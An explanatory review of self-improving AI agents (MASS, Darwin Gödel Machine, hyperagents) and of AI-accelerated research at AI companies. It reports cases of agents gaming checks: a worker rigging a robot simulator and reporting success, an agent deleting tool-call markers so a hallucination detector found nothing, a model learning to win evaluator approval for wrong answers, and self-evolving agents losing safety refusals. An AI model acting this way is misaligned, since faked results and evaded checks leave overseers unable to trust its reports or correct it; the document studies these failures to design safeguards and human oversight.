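Lee and colleagues delete the workflow from the orchestrator's prompt before fine-tuning. The training data then shows only a task followed by the actions of an orchestrator organizing a team, so the model learns to organize a team without instructions to do so. The data also includes the workers' conversations, so the same model learns both to assign jobs and to do them.

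### What the limits prevent

The search can change only the text of the workflow. The tools, the judge's instructions and the training procedure stay fixed, so the model can't make its work look better by rewriting the judge's instructions. Unlike a hyperagent, it also can't redesign the improvement process.

When the team produces training records, it must also follow fixed rules. Each worker must be a separate call to the model, and the orchestrator may not write the analysis code itself. A worker can start only when its input files exist, and the orchestrator must check each result before any agent uses it. These rules prevent the model from doing all the work alone, as it did in at least 103 successful runs without them, even though its prompt included a workflow. They also prevent workers from overwriting each other's files, but they can't ensure that a result is correct.

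### The results of two cycles

Lee and colleagues started with Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model from Alibaba. They used 12 research programming tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy, and kept three out of training. A fourth yielded no training data because the search found no workflow better than the one it started from. The remaining eight supplied 119 training records in the first cycle.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the models' work on the three test tasks, which each model did from the task prompt alone. MASS never received the verdicts. The first-cycle model won 53.9% of verdicts against the original. The second-cycle model won 60.8% against the first-cycle model and 69.9% against the original.

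The second cycle therefore gained more than the first, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The first figure comes from 30 pairs of outputs, with six verdicts on each pair. With so few pairs, chance often moves a win rate by about nine points and occasionally by twice that. Only the combined gain from both cycles is reasonably clear.

Public benchmarks gave a mixed picture. The table shows average scores with their standard deviations over repeated trials:

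| Benchmark | Original model | After cycle 1 | After cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench (% solved) | 28.8 ± 1.5 | 30.4 ± 2.0 | 31.7 ± 2.0 |
| MLR-Bench (0–10) | 1.58 ± 0.38 | 1.80 ± 0.30 | 2.40 ± 0.28 |
| AstaBench (0–1) | 0.053 ± 0.002 | 0.055 ± 0.004 | 0.067 ± 0.017 |
| DSBench (0–1) | 0.473 ± 0.029 | 0.465 ± 0.011 | 0.482 ± 0.025 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (% solved) | 37.5 ± 2.2 | 35.3 ± 2.1 | 35.2 ± 1.7 |
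| SWE-bench Verified (% solved) | 62.6 ± 1.4 | 61.8 ± 1.9 | 61.1 ± 0.6 |

On the first four benchmarks, which test research and data analysis, the final model's score per output token was 1.2 to 1.6 times the original's. Some of that gain came from shorter outputs. On DSBench, the score rose by only 2%, so the model must have used at least roughly 15% fewer tokens to reach a ratio of 1.2 or more.

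On MLR-Bench and AstaBench, the gains came with more finished reports. Each MLR-Bench task requires a complete research paper, and an attempt without one scores zero. The original model produced a paper in 31 of 60 attempts and the final model in 50, but the average score of those papers fell slightly, from 3.07 to 2.88. Finishing more papers is an improvement, but the additional papers may be on harder tasks, so these averages can't show whether the research got better or worse. None of the models called a worker in any MLR-Bench attempt, so teamwork during the test can't explain the gain there.

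The small drops on the two coding benchmarks could be chance, but they are worth watching because fine-tuning changes the model for every task, while a workflow affects only the task it is used for.

### How much one instruction achieves

Training did make the models delegate more often on the group's own research tasks. Given a bare prompt, the original model delegated work in 1 of 110 runs, the first-cycle model in 48, and the second-cycle model in 87.

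But the original model could already run a team. When Lee and colleagues told it to choose three to six specialists and follow the team rules, it delegated in all 110 runs. With the same instruction, the first-cycle model won 53.5% of verdicts against it, compared with 62.4% on the same 11 tasks without the instruction. The drop is approximate because the two comparisons use different runs of the original model. Most of the first cycle's advantage apparently came from a tendency to form teams, which a user could have produced with a paragraph of instructions. Lee and colleagues don't report this check for the second-cycle model.

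The first-cycle model also did much worse than the teams it had learned from. It won 17.3% of verdicts against their best runs, which used a workflow designed for the task and had been picked for quality.

### Whether the loop is recursive

MASS trains the model only to do tasks, so any improvement in how it designs workflows is a side effect. To test for such an improvement, Lee and colleagues had the original model carry out its own workflows and those designed by the first-cycle model. Results from the first-cycle model's workflows won 64% of verdicts. Because the original model did the work in both cases, the difference must come from the workflows.

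This is fairly good evidence that the first cycle made the system better at improving its workflows. It doesn't show that the model itself became better at designing them, because each search also used its own generation's workers and judge. The first-cycle model may have found better workflows because it had better runs to learn from. Its skill at carrying out workflows grew at least as much. When both models carried out the same new workflows, the first-cycle model won 71% of the time.

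A better designer also seemed to help. When the original model was the worker, replacing both the judge and the designer with GPT-5.5 helped more than replacing only the judge. With both replaced, the search found successful workflows much sooner, though the original model alone eventually found one for 11 of the 12 tasks. Lee and colleagues conclude that the designer limits the speed of the search. They did not replace the designer alone, so part of the benefit may come from combining a stronger designer with a stronger judge.

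The design of MASS can therefore fairly be called recursive, and the workflow test supports that description for one cycle. To show that recursion caused the second cycle's gain, Lee and colleagues would need to rerun that cycle with the original model still designing the workflows and judging the results. If that run improved just as much, the gain would come from additional training rather than a better improver. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* similarly finds that some systems in the field have improved how they produce later updates, but that none has shown reliable acceleration.

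### How far self-judging can drift

If a model's judgment drifts, MASS will pick worse records, and training on them could make the next judge worse. Over two cycles, however, the model's agreement with the outside judges rose from 73% to 91% and then 93%.

A model's judgments can agree with those of other language models and still be wrong. In one robotics test, the first-cycle model's simulated robot failed to push an object and pull a lever. A worker then changed the simulator so that objects moved straight to their goals, and reported success. The outside judges preferred this result in five of six verdicts. If this happened on a training task and the model's own judge also preferred the faked result, fine-tuning would teach the next model to cheat in the same way.

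Longer training on a model's own verdicts can make the model less accurate. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward when an evaluator answered questions about its solutions favourably. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to get a "yes" from the evaluator for wrong solutions. Including known answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

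MASS probably optimizes less strongly against its judge because it trains the model to imitate a limited set of selected runs instead of continually adjusting it to earn a higher score. But two cycles are too few to show what would happen after ten. If the model being trained is already among the strongest, there may also be no stronger model to reveal the drift, as GPT-5.5 could here. Adding some tasks with known answers to every cycle seems an easy precaution.

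Bad luck can mislead the search even when the judge is sound. In one case, the team ran the same workflow twice with the same random seed. The first run won all six outside verdicts against the original model's bare run. The second got stuck rechecking the same log file and lost all six. The search runs each workflow only once, so it can easily discard a good one.

### Team records compared with single-agent records

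Lee and colleagues expected a team's records to be better training material than those of one agent, because they split a long project into short jobs. To test this, they trained separate copies of the original model on different records:

| Training records | Tokens used in training | Win rate against original model |
|---|---|---|
| 17 from single agents | 1.8 million | 44.0% |
| 17 from teams | 3.6 million | 56.0% |
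| 78 from single agents | 9.1 million | 59.0% |
| 290 from single agents | 42.0 million | 64.0% |
| 119 from teams (the first-cycle model) | 28.8 million | 68.3% |

The model trained on 119 team records did better than the one trained on 290 single-agent records, even though the single-agent records used more than 1.4 times as many tokens. But the team records came from eight tasks and the single-agent records from only four, and the training procedures differed somewhat. Four of the five tasks in this comparison were also training tasks. On the fifth, the model trained on 119 team records and the one trained on 78 single-agent records both won 48.3%, no better than the original model.

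The token counts also leave out the tokens used to generate the records. A team run generated about 142,000 tokens on average and a single-agent run about 59,000, so 119 team records and 290 single-agent records each take about 17 million tokens to generate. The team records also require the workflow search. It is therefore unclear whether the advantage in training saves computation overall.

### Other ways to train on several roles

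*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also has one model play several roles, but trains it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to earn more reward. A proposer writes questions, a solver answers them and a judge scores both. The proposer's reward includes the question's difficulty, which is 1 minus the solver's average score. An impossible question would score well on difficulty, so the judge also rates each question's quality, and the system keeps only those rated at least 0.7.

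This raised the scores of Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, by an average of 4.54% across several benchmarks. The judge's reward depends only on putting its score in the right format, so nothing directly trains it to be accurate. MASS doesn't train its judge directly either, but Lee and colleagues did compare the judge's verdicts with outside ones.

Other researchers train an agent on a team's work only once. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes Chain-of-Agents, which trained an agent on 16,433 filtered records from an expert team. This can produce a cheaper agent, but the process isn't recursive because the new agent doesn't design a better team.

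### One stronger model or a team

A team usually uses more computing than one agent, and that alone may explain its better results. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers, on questions that required combining several facts. With 500 tokens, a single agent averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions. Two debating agents with an aggregator averaged 38.0%, and workers in sequence averaged 37.6%. Teams did better than the single agent at 100 tokens, but that is too few for useful reasoning.

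Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that a team makes from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the full text does. The theorem assumes that the agent makes perfect use of the full text, and real models lose track of details in long or cluttered prompts. A good summary can then help, which is why Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up on such material.

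Messages also use tokens. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts each message twice, once for writing and once for reading. If six workers each send the orchestrator a 1,000-token report, communication takes about 12,000 tokens that a single agent could have used on the task.

Long research projects may favour teams more than short questions do. In the group's earlier study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a workflow refined twice beat the same model at its maximum reasoning effort on 20 of 30 research tasks. But the search had refined each workflow on the same task and judging criteria used in the final comparison, and the single agent had no such preparation. In the MASS study, judges preferred the team's work to a single agent's in 85.1% of verdicts. This fell to 80.0% when the two had generated similar amounts of text, but only ten pairs met that condition. The team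 also had extra instructions to check its work.

For a question that fits easily in one prompt, a single agent with the whole budget is the better default. For a long project with many files, a plain instruction to form a team is worth trying first, since it recovered most of the first cycle's advantage without any training. Fine-tuning makes more sense for someone who can spread the cost over many similar projects. A stronger model can also be used in a team, and in MASS the better-trained model gained more from the same workflows.

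## Evaluation and human oversight of agents that edit themselves

In one MASS test, a worker changed the simulator that tested its robot and then reported success. In an earlier side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop agents from making up tool results. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that exposed the made-up results.

### The missing markers

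The experiment began with a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a conversation grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one log, six Django tests appear to run and pass, but the model made up the whole output. Sakana AI notes that such a log stays in the agent's context, so the agent later treats the invented result as real.

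When an agent actually used a tool, its code wrote special markers into the log. A model that made up a tool call would imitate the log and copy the markers into its own text. The scoring therefore used a separate program to search that text for markers and counted any it found as a sign of a made-up call.

Each agent worked on three SWE-bench tasks. An agent that made something up scored zero on that task. Otherwise it earned one point, plus up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average across the tasks, so the maximum was 2.

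In a run of 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 without cheating, in a lineage that learned to detect invented tool use and cut it from the text. Another scored 2.0 after only two edits. The second edit replaced the markers with a different record of each tool call, although the instructions said to leave the markers alone. The model then had no markers to copy, so the checking program found nothing, and the agent kept inventing results.

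It is unclear whether the model did this deliberately. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking program from the agents, and a comment in the edited code describes the change as a switch to a structured format, which sounds like routine tidying. The instruction about the markers hinted that they mattered, though. Whatever the model intended, a system that favours high scorers will favour an edit that breaks the check.

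Zhang and colleagues saw more gaming when agents could read the checking program, so hiding it helped somewhat. Hiding it could not solve the problem, though, because the program checked a log that the agent's own code had written. A safer design would have the software that runs the tools keep its own record outside the agent's code and compare it with the model's output.

Sakana AI says the researchers caught the trick because the archive records every change, which let them trace the perfect score back to the edit that produced it.

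### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

The main safeguard is to keep the evaluator, the test data and the agent's permissions outside the code that the agent can edit. An agent that can edit the evaluator can raise its own score, and one that can read the test data can copy the answers. If it can extend its own permissions, it can get around both restrictions. The marker incident shows that the evaluator's inputs need the same protection.

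In their work on hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues ran all agent-written code in Docker containers, which isolate a program from the rest of the computer. The agents could work on only a limited set of files and had no general internet access, though they could install common software packages from a mirror. The system also limited their running time, memory and computing power. It logged every prompt, tool call, output, code change, failure and test result, and the researchers published the logs.

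A container limits the damage that a faulty agent can do, but it doesn't make the score reliable. The agent that removed the markers didn't need to leave its sandbox to do so. The separation has to exist in the code as well as in the design. It was incomplete in the released hyperagent code, where agents could access answers to programming tasks. Roesner and Kohno found that corrupted evaluation tasks can leave lasting faults in later versions of an agent, so the tasks also need protection at their source.

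Zhang and colleagues concede that their hidden test tasks prevent direct leaks but don't stop agents from gaming the training score. That score guides the search for a hundred rounds or more, and the hidden test comes only at the end. A large gap between the two scores can reveal gaming, but by then the search has used up its budget and the trick may have spread through much of the archive.

### What a fixed evaluator costs

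Zhang and colleagues say that fixing the evaluator and the choice of parents makes their experiments safer and more stable, but limits how much of itself the system can change. (In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the search process was fixed for a different reason. Letting agents rewrite it would have taken far more computing than Zhang and colleagues could afford.)

A fixed evaluator can also be wrong. The paper-reviewing agents learned to predict past acceptance decisions, including any bias in them, and Zhang and colleagues warn that optimizing for such decisions could make the bias worse. AIDE² repaired a faulty scoring script during its run. If it had been strictly barred from changing the evaluator, the fault would have remained until a person noticed it.

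One compromise is to let only people change the evaluator. An agent that finds a broken test could then report it and wait for a repair. Zhang and colleagues recommend varied tests that people refresh from time to time, along with additional measures and human oversight. In the earlier study, they suggested including a component that agents can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system.

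This gives up the full self-modification of a Gödel machine, but so far the loss looks small. When hyperagents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, the rules they wrote did no better than the researchers' rule. There is less evidence about agents that rewrite their evaluators, and the marker incident is a good reason to be careful with them.

### Selecting on tasks the agent has not learned from

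Held-out tasks can do more if the system uses them during the search. Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, built an agent that keeps its language model fixed and rewrites a short text of strategies, skills and procedures. The text goes into the prompt before each task. One round works as follows:

1. The agent attempts one set of tasks with the current text.
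2. The model reads the results and rewrites the text.
3. The system scores the new text on a separate set of tasks.
4. If the new text does at least as well as the current one, the next round starts from it.
5. The system saves the new text as its final choice only if it beats the best score so far.

The search starts with an empty text. If no rewrite beats that, the system returns the original agent.

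On simulated household tasks, the method raised the success rate from 64.6% to 69.3%. On an online shopping benchmark, no rewrite beat the original agent, so the system kept the original. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites its notes without this check, scored 0.14 on the shopping tasks, while the unmodified agent scored 0.43.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran their method without the gate, choosing the final text by its score on the tasks used to develop it. That text scored 100% on those tasks and 66.7% on the test, compared with 67.3% on the test with the gate. The researchers call the 33-point drop severe overfitting, but the agent did about equally well on new tasks with or without the gate. In this experiment, the gate mainly prevented a misleading score, which matters to someone deciding whether to use the agent.

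The gate requires another round of tests after every rewrite, and the agent can't learn from the tasks set aside for those tests. The gate may also reject a good rewrite that scores poorly by chance. The selection tasks become less reliable with reuse, so someone has to keep supplying new ones. If a system tests 20 equally good versions on the same 50 tasks, and each solves about half, the highest score will be about 13 percentage points above that version's true level by luck.

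Nguyen and colleagues call their method "safe", but they mean only that it shouldn't make the agent score lower than the original. That guarantee covers only the tasks used to choose the new version. On two of the four benchmarks, the chosen version scored slightly below the original agent, though both differences could be due to chance.

The private grade in AIDE² is a similar gate and may have reduced gaming there. But such a gate would not have stopped the agent that removed the markers, because the same check would have found no markers on new tasks either.

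### How safety can change while the score rises

An accurate score can still leave out something important. Refusing to write harmful code doesn't raise a score on bug fixes, so a search that selects agents by that score does not favor agents that refuse. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call self-improvement that leads to unintended harm "misevolution" and measure it in several systems.

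One was SE-Agent, a coding agent that spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified and stored the strategies it had learned. Another was AFlow, which spent 20 rounds searching for a better way to combine model calls on programming exercises. Both then received requests for harmful programs:

| | Before | After | After, with a caution in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent, requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
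| SE-Agent, harmful requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow, requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow, harmful requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

These are large changes, and the cautions reversed only a small part of them. AFlow found a harmless-looking workflow that writes three answers and picks one. The selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which could be the most dangerous one when the request is harmful. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine also writes several patches and picks one, so it could have the same problem.

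Changing the weights had a similar effect. Every model that trained on tasks it generated itself became less safe. In two longer runs, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. Additional safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

Other results from Shao and colleagues are harder to interpret. In 65.5% of their tool-building cases, an agent built an unsafe tool or used a sound one carelessly. They chose the cases to expose such faults and report no comparison with agents that build no tools, so the figure doesn't show that self-improvement made the agents less safe. In another test, a simulated customer service agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and soon began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The test shows that one event can change an agent that learns from memory, but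 not how often that would happen in real use.

The best evidence that ordinary experience can weaken safety comes from *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave seven language models memories from harmless tasks only and left the weights unchanged. Every model then carried out more harmful requests than before on all three safety benchmarks. On harmful browser tasks, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chance could explain some of the individual increases, but not an increase in all 21 comparisons.

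In a version where the memory kept growing as the agent worked, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 51%. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with additional instructions of the same length, the rate was only 38%, so longer prompts don't explain the change. Their explanation is that an agent learns from memories of completed tasks how to proceed but not when to stop. The effect was stronger when the agent retrieved more memories at once, and no model returned to its original level of safety.

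Memories of refusals limited the damage, but the agents then succeeded less often on harmless tasks, probably because they had become too ready to refuse. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these systems need better control over what goes into memory.

The agents in these experiments learned from memory and did not rewrite their own code, and their language models date from 2025 or earlier. Hyperagents also write themselves lasting notes, though, so they could drift in the same way, and reviewing their code changes would probably not reveal the drift. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes an index that tracks changes in the meaning, wording, structure and distribution of a system's outputs, along with constraints that no improvement may break. The index can show that behaviour has changed, but a person still has to decide whether the change is harmful.

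### Drift in groups of agents

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, go further and argue that a group of agents can't keep improving in complete isolation and also stay safe. They use the theorem that Tran and Kiela applied to teams. Let S be the human standard of safe behaviour and A the state of all the agents at round t. If the agents learn only from each other's output, then

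I(S; A at round t+1) ≤ I(S; A at round t)

so the agents can never regain information about the standard once they have lost it. But the theorem allows the two sides to be equal, so it doesn't prove that the agents lose anything.

Wang, Li and colleagues derive an actual loss of behaviour by assuming that a behaviour fades when it is missing from the training data. Suppose the right response to a rare kind of request makes up one in 1,000 of the agents' outputs, and each round trains on 1,000 samples. The chance that the response never appears in a given round is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it fades a little each time it is missing, it becomes more likely to be missing from later rounds.

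Safety could plausibly erode this way, but erosion isn't inevitable. An outside evaluator or a person who corrects the agents breaks the isolation. Most of the systems in the earlier sections also don't change the model's weights, so they never train on their own output. MASS comes closer to the theorem's conditions, because it trains a model on runs that the model itself has judged.

Wang, Li and colleagues also describe cases from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents there built up an invented religion called Crustafarianism, and some added details to a plan for destroying human civilization. The researchers picked these cases and don't say how often other agents objected. They classify one exchange about a leaked password key as collusion, even though the agents who replied warned others not to use the key and recommended replacing it. For two small closed systems, they report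 results consistent with their theory.

### What a reviewer can check

The main runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine each produced 80 versions, and the five hyperagent runs on paper review and robot rewards produced about 500 in total. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each code change, reviewing 80 changes takes 20 hours, which is manageable during a two-week run. Reviewing 500 takes 125 hours, or about three working weeks.

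The logs can be too long for a person to read in full. Editing used about 33 million tokens in one hyperagent run, which would take more than 1,600 hours to read at 250 words a minute, though much of that is text the model rereads at every step. Reviewers therefore have to choose what to read, and sudden jumps in score, such as a perfect score after two edits, are a sensible place to start. It is also worth reviewing every edit in the lineage of an agent that someone plans to use. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run had only six edits in its lineage.

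Reviewers also need to test how new versions behave, because they can miss problems if they only read the changes. A reviewer who didn't know what the evaluator looked for could easily have approved the edit that removed the markers. The memories in Zhao and colleagues' study were individually harmless, so a person checking each entry would have had no reason to reject any of them. The tests should include both harmful requests that an agent should refuse and harmless ones that it should complete.

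Zhang and colleagues suggest including safety in the evaluation criteria. That would keep the search from discarding safety, but would also favour agents that exploit gaps in the safety tests. A reviewer should therefore keep some of the safety tests out of the score.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, nobody has to approve an edit before later versions build on it. Zhang and colleagues consider replacing a human judge with a model trained on human preferences, but they doubt that the model would be reliable or would keep up as human values change. The model would also become part of the evaluator and need the same protection.

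Faults are harder to trace when agents share ideas. In an ordinary archive, a reviewer can go back through an agent's ancestors until the fault disappears. In Group-Evolving Agents and MetaShare, an agent can also take ideas from other lineages, so the log has to list which shared records were in the prompt for each edit.

Finding the source doesn't settle who is responsible, especially if different teams run the lineages. The team that wrote the original tool may have used it safely, and the team that copied it may never have read it. The clearest rule is that whoever deploys the combined agent is responsible for all of its code, whatever laws and outside assessors may add. This gives the deployer a reason to check borrowed code. The rule would be unfair if the team that wrote the tool had hidden a known fault, so teams that contribute to a shared pool should have to disclose the faults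 they know about.

### Joint improvement or more autonomy

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster argue that AI that improves itself without people is dangerous and may take a long time to achieve. They want people to do more than review, so they propose that developers instead build AI that is good at doing research with people, from finding ideas to running experiments. They want the researchers to improve along with the AI, and expect this approach to be faster and safer.

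The experiments so far give this proposal some support, since they suggest that a little human help could replace a lot of computing. Researchers made the Darwin Gödel Machine useful for paper review by rewriting its diagnosis prompt, and one extra sentence in the first hyperagent's prompt would probably have saved many rounds of search.

The case for more autonomy is that people are slow and their help doesn't scale. Zhang and colleagues hope that self-improving AI could let science progress faster than people can move it. Their hyperagents already adapt to new kinds of task without human help. AIDE² ran 100 steps in eight days, which would have taken 20 weeks if a reviewer had approved one step per working day.

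People don't need to approve every step. Reviewing only the seven versions that AIDE² accepted, at one per working day, would have added about a week and a half. A system that keeps an archive has no such short list, since any working agent in it may become a parent. A reviewer could still approve agents before anyone uses them outside the sandbox.

A harder objection to joint improvement is that an AI system's edits may become too complex for its human partners to understand, in which case their approval would no longer provide much safety. Weston and Foerster propose improving the people's abilities too, but that may not be enough if the AI improves much faster. Developers could test whether human partners can still judge the edits by planting faults in some of them and measuring how many the partners catch. Joint work that speeds up AI research also leaves less time to find such problems.

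The two positions overlap. Foerster also co-wrote *Hyperagents*, which warns that self-improving systems could change faster than people can audit them. Liu and van der Schaar's division of labour, in which people set the goals and limits and the agent manages its own learning, would fit either position. For current systems, it seems reasonable to let agents edit their own scaffolds freely inside a sandbox, while people control the evaluator, the permissions and the decision to use an agent outside it.

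## AI companies using models to build new models

The agents in the earlier sections mostly edited scaffolds, and a test could show within hours whether an edit had helped. At an AI company, staff use the current model to write code, run experiments and tune training, and the gain arrives only with the next model, usually months later. The next model has new weights, so the company can't undo one bad decision by restoring a file. The company also produces only a few generations a year, while a hyperagent run produces about a hundred.

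OpenAI researchers use the model GPT-5.6 Sol throughout development, from debugging training systems to running experiments, according to The Decoder. Sol also post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from a fairly vague prompt. Post-training comes after a model has learned from large amounts of text, and it shapes how the model follows instructions and solves problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", according to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷. Its next goal is a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

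### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an article from June 2026, reports the best-known figure, that as of May Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic counted lines that went into production and could be attributed to Claude from its records. The records have gaps, and some of the other lines came from ordinary code generators, so people wrote less than the remaining 20%. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code.

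In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, it polled 130 research staff, and their median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

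Such polls are weak evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In METR's early 2025 trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. A new trial would be better evidence than a poll, but METR (2026) found that many developers now refuse to work without AI, which probably makes the measured speed-up too low.

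Anthropic's tests of its models avoid some of these problems. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The comparison between models is fair, but the result doesn't mean that real training became 52 times as fast, because the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

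Agents have run a research project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

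Models' ability to choose the next research step is harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models for a next step without showing them what followed. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model five months earlier, was 51%, and the difference is probably not due to chance. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, Claude preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so the 64% figure greatly understates researchers' judgment.

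### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Suppose a research project takes a team 100 working days, and AI then makes the coding ten times as fast:

| Stage | Days before | Days after |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 30 | 3 |
| Setting up and running experiments | 40 | 40 |
| Choosing questions and interpreting results | 20 | 20 |
| Reviewing code | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 73 |

The team now works 100/73 = 1.37 times as fast. If the coding took no time, the project would still take 70 days, so the team could never work more than 1.43 times as fast as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. You could learn almost nothing about the team's pace from the share of code that AI writes, even if it wrote all of the code in this example.

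More code can also slow down review. If review takes 20 days because there is more to read, the total rises to 83 days and the gain shrinks to 1.20 times. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck. It now has Claude check every proposed change as well, and estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

The calculation assumes that the team keeps doing the same work in the same proportions. In practice, a team can use cheap code to save on other things, for instance by building a better simulator and running fewer experiments. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, uses a standard economic formula that allows for this:

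speed-up of researchers = (growth in code output)^(share of time once spent coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, they get 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much done. For the team in the table, the formula gives 10^0.3, or about 2.0, times as much instead of 1.37. The effect of faster coding therefore depends heavily on how far code can replace other work.

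Kwa's best estimate is that AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers by about 2.5 times. This is lower than the formula's result because AI may write longer code for the same job, and because people ask it for programs they hardly need. If AI code is 1.8 times as long, a rough figure from METR's early trial, the speed-up falls to around 2 times. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. His estimate also covers only the researchers' speed, but progress depends on computing power too. Under one proposed formula, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast with the same computing power speed up overall research by about 1.8 times.

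### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The broadest attempt to measure the total effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

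The main public measure was an Anthropic index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, it has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the scores are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The conclusion also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*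 that the public models alone would also fit a single jump with Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled, that would mean AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. The 80% figure is an informed judgment, because Anthropic's year can't be rerun without AI for comparison, the way the hyperagent search could be rerun with a fixed meta agent.

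Readers can't check that judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic says this information could speed up other developers, which is plausible. But the public has to take METR's word for the 80% and for its finding that no clear bottleneck would prevent further acceleration.

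METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free tokens and needs the company's permission for future access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

It matters whether the true figure is just under or just over 2, because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026 the company said publicly that the speed-up had not reached 2. Its private estimate was only slightly below 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's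 Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more. Suppose half of all progress comes from training compute and half from better methods. If compute grows at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it must speed up ninefold, since √9 = 3.

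Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, puts the figure at 4 to 9 times, or perhaps 10 because good ideas get harder to find. The formula for overall progress in Kwa's note gives only 3.5 times. Because these two simple models give such different answers, the doubling is weak evidence of how much AI helps each researcher.

### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI report
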